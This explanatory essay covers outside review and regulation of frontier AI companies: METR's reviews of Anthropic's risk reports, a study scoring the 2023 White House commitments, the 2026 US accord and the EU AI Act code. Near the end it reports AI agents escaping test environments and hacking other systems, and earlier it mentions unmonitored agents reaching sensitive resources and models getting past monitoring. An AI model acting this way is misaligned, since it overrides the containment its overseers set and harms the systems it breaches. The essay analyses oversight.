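Some revisions to safety frameworks are harmless or even useful. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company changed its thresholds between February and August 2026 for models that automate AI research or help develop new biological and chemical weapons. Early thresholds were guesses about models that did not exist yet, and a company that learns more should correct them. But a company under pressure to launch would also describe a loosened threshold as a correction. An outside expert who can see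 the test results might be able to tell the difference.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, has tried to do this for Anthropic. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers three dangers, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The first is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model pursues goals its developers don't want. The second is automated research, where AI speeds up the development of AI, and the third is chemical and biological weapons.

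| METR's review | Part of Anthropic's argument | What METR concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| 20 October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Risk was probably low, but the report could not rule out misalignment |
| 5 November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Risk was low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

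In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from its models as of July was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They placed less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

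The reason matters as much as the verdict. In a rough model, a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable of causing one, and to get past the company's monitoring. Suppose the chances are 10%, 1% and 50%:

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%.

If the next model is no better aligned or monitored but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk becomes

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%,

which is fifty times as high. These numbers are invented, and the three chances are not really independent. But they show why limited ability is a poor foundation for a safety case at a company whose business is to make models more able. Anthropic has released newer models since July.

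The November review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold in the company's own policy. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before there is much danger. However, they suggest that Anthropic interpreted a doubtful result more favourably than an informed outsider would have. With Opus 4, it had treated a doubtful result as a reason for stronger safeguards.

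#### What outside review has changed

The May review apparently led Anthropic to revise the public report. METR (2026) published an updated version of its review in which it anticipated changes to that report. Anthropic then gave METR much better access for the November work, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. The October reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

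METR's better access came with more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, especially for anyone worried about an AI race, but readers then have to trust METR much as they previously had to trust Anthropic.

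Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the October review. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Even so, if a company can block publication, the published reviews may be the more favourable ones, and the public would not know how many others there were. METR's right to disclose redactions in its November work is a considerable improvement.

Anthropic deserves some credit for these reviews, because few companies publish an argument detailed enough for an outsider to criticise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also notes that the company volunteered alarming facts, such as an instance in which unmonitored AI agents had access to sensitive resources. There seems to be no public case so far of a METR review stopping or delaying a model.

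### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

In 2023, 15 AI companies also made eight joint voluntary commitments at the Biden administration's request, and Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The commitments included having people attack the companies' models to find faults, protecting unreleased model weights, and publishing the models' abilities and limits. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, just as most programmers face none for breaking the ACM code.

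Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined how well the 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no requirements, mostly in the White House's own words. Two researchers judged each company on each requirement, 480 judgements in all, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the judgements and settled the rest in discussion with colleagues.

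The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple had the lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The results for single requirements are more informative than the totals:

| Requirement | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Report uses to avoid | 15 |
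| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 |
| Attack-test the model for every listed risk | 2 |
| Give trust and safety teams real power | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

As in the transparency index, companies were most willing to describe their models' abilities. Far fewer showed that they had done the work that does not attract customers. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 requirements, but the researchers found too little evidence that it reported its model's limitations or gave its safety teams enough resources or authority.

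Protection of the weights was the weakest area. Eleven companies scored zero on all three requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two each, and Google and Amazon apparently met one each, so the average was

(3 × 2 + 2 × 1) ÷ (16 × 3) = 17%.

Wang and colleagues give this figure in their summary, but their results section has 22.9%, which doesn't fit the individual scores. The next weakest area they highlight was encouraging outsiders to report faults, for instance with cash rewards. The average score there was 34%, and eight companies scored zero. These low scores are odd because rewards work only if people have heard of them.

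#### What public evidence can and cannot show

A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may still have kept its promise privately, since the 2023 commitments mostly did not oblige companies to publish anything. This matters most for the model weights, because explaining exactly how they are guarded helps thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company showed that it met each of the security requirements.

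Other scores are too generous. Half the companies did not make audio or image models, so they automatically got full marks on the four requirements about labelling AI-made sound and pictures. Without those 32 points, the average across all judgements would be about 50%. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The researchers credited any constructive step, partly because a promise to "protect children" is too vague to judge in any other way.

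The biggest gap is that the study has no comparison to show what companies would have done without signing. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, and the eight that signed two months later scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were already closer to the first group's normal business. If so, the high scores are not evidence that signing changed anything. The automated part of their search also went back to the start of 2023, half a year before anyone signed, so a company could have earned some points for work it had already done.

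A year after the first seven companies signed, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked them directly about their progress and found a similar pattern. The six that replied had done more on technical measures and safety research than on sharing information or public reporting.

Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, fit each company's role and include a way for the public to check them. For example, each company could report after six months what it had done and what it would have done without the commitment. Companies would probably answer the second part in a way that makes themselves look good, but researchers would still have a specific claim to test.

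### The September 2026 accord

The Trump administration obtained new pledges on 29 September 2026, when Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (listed in some reports as xAI, its AI business) signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not sign this one. The six companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, give the responsible staff enough authority, bring in outside evaluators and have an independent board committee review progress.

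The accord is voluntary, as CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* reports, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The White House announced no way to enforce it. The accord also named no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

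Deadlines were announced on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce technical controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reports that these controls are meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the summer's incidents. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by then.

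The accord is more precise than the 2023 commitments, because anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. It also fits its signatories better, since there are only six and it focuses on the most advanced models. But it has the same weakness on verification. It sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The announced terms also leave open what the auditors may see, which standard they will apply and whether anyone outside the company will read the result.

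Those details largely determine whether an audit is useful. In New York, the audits of hiring tools showed how much an auditor depends on the client's data. METR had worked with Anthropic for months, but its October review was still based on a document that Anthropic wrote. A company would meet the accord's terms even if it hired an auditor in the last week of December with no agreed access and no deadline. The consequences for any of the six companies that missed a date are also unclear, beyond the president's displeasure, which may matter to a company with many federal contracts.

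### The European code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but its chapter on safety and security describes one accepted way to comply with a law, the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks to society, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. It presumes that any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train belongs in this group.

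A company that follows the chapter must write a safety framework and send it to the European Commission's AI Office. The framework must cover four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The company sets its own risk levels, explains what it will do when a model reaches them, and gives the office a report on each new model. It should normally have independent evaluators test the model too.

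A company that hasn't signed can comply in another way, but it must persuade the office that its method is good enough. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

This changes the penalties for a broken promise. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to examine models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, roughly a thousand times the most that New York could fine an employer in a year for using an unaudited hiring tool.

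The companies still set the thresholds. If a company sets them high enough, it can follow its framework perfectly and still release a dangerous model. The AI Office can object that the framework is inadequate, but to win that argument it would need experts who understand the tests as well as the company's staff do. The Office has not yet had to show publicly that it can win such a dispute.

According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

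Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law will apply to companies mainly once they release a model, and a company could keep using a more dangerous one in its own laboratories. Otherwise, the Commission will have to decide how much containment is enough when testers have deliberately removed a model's safeguards.
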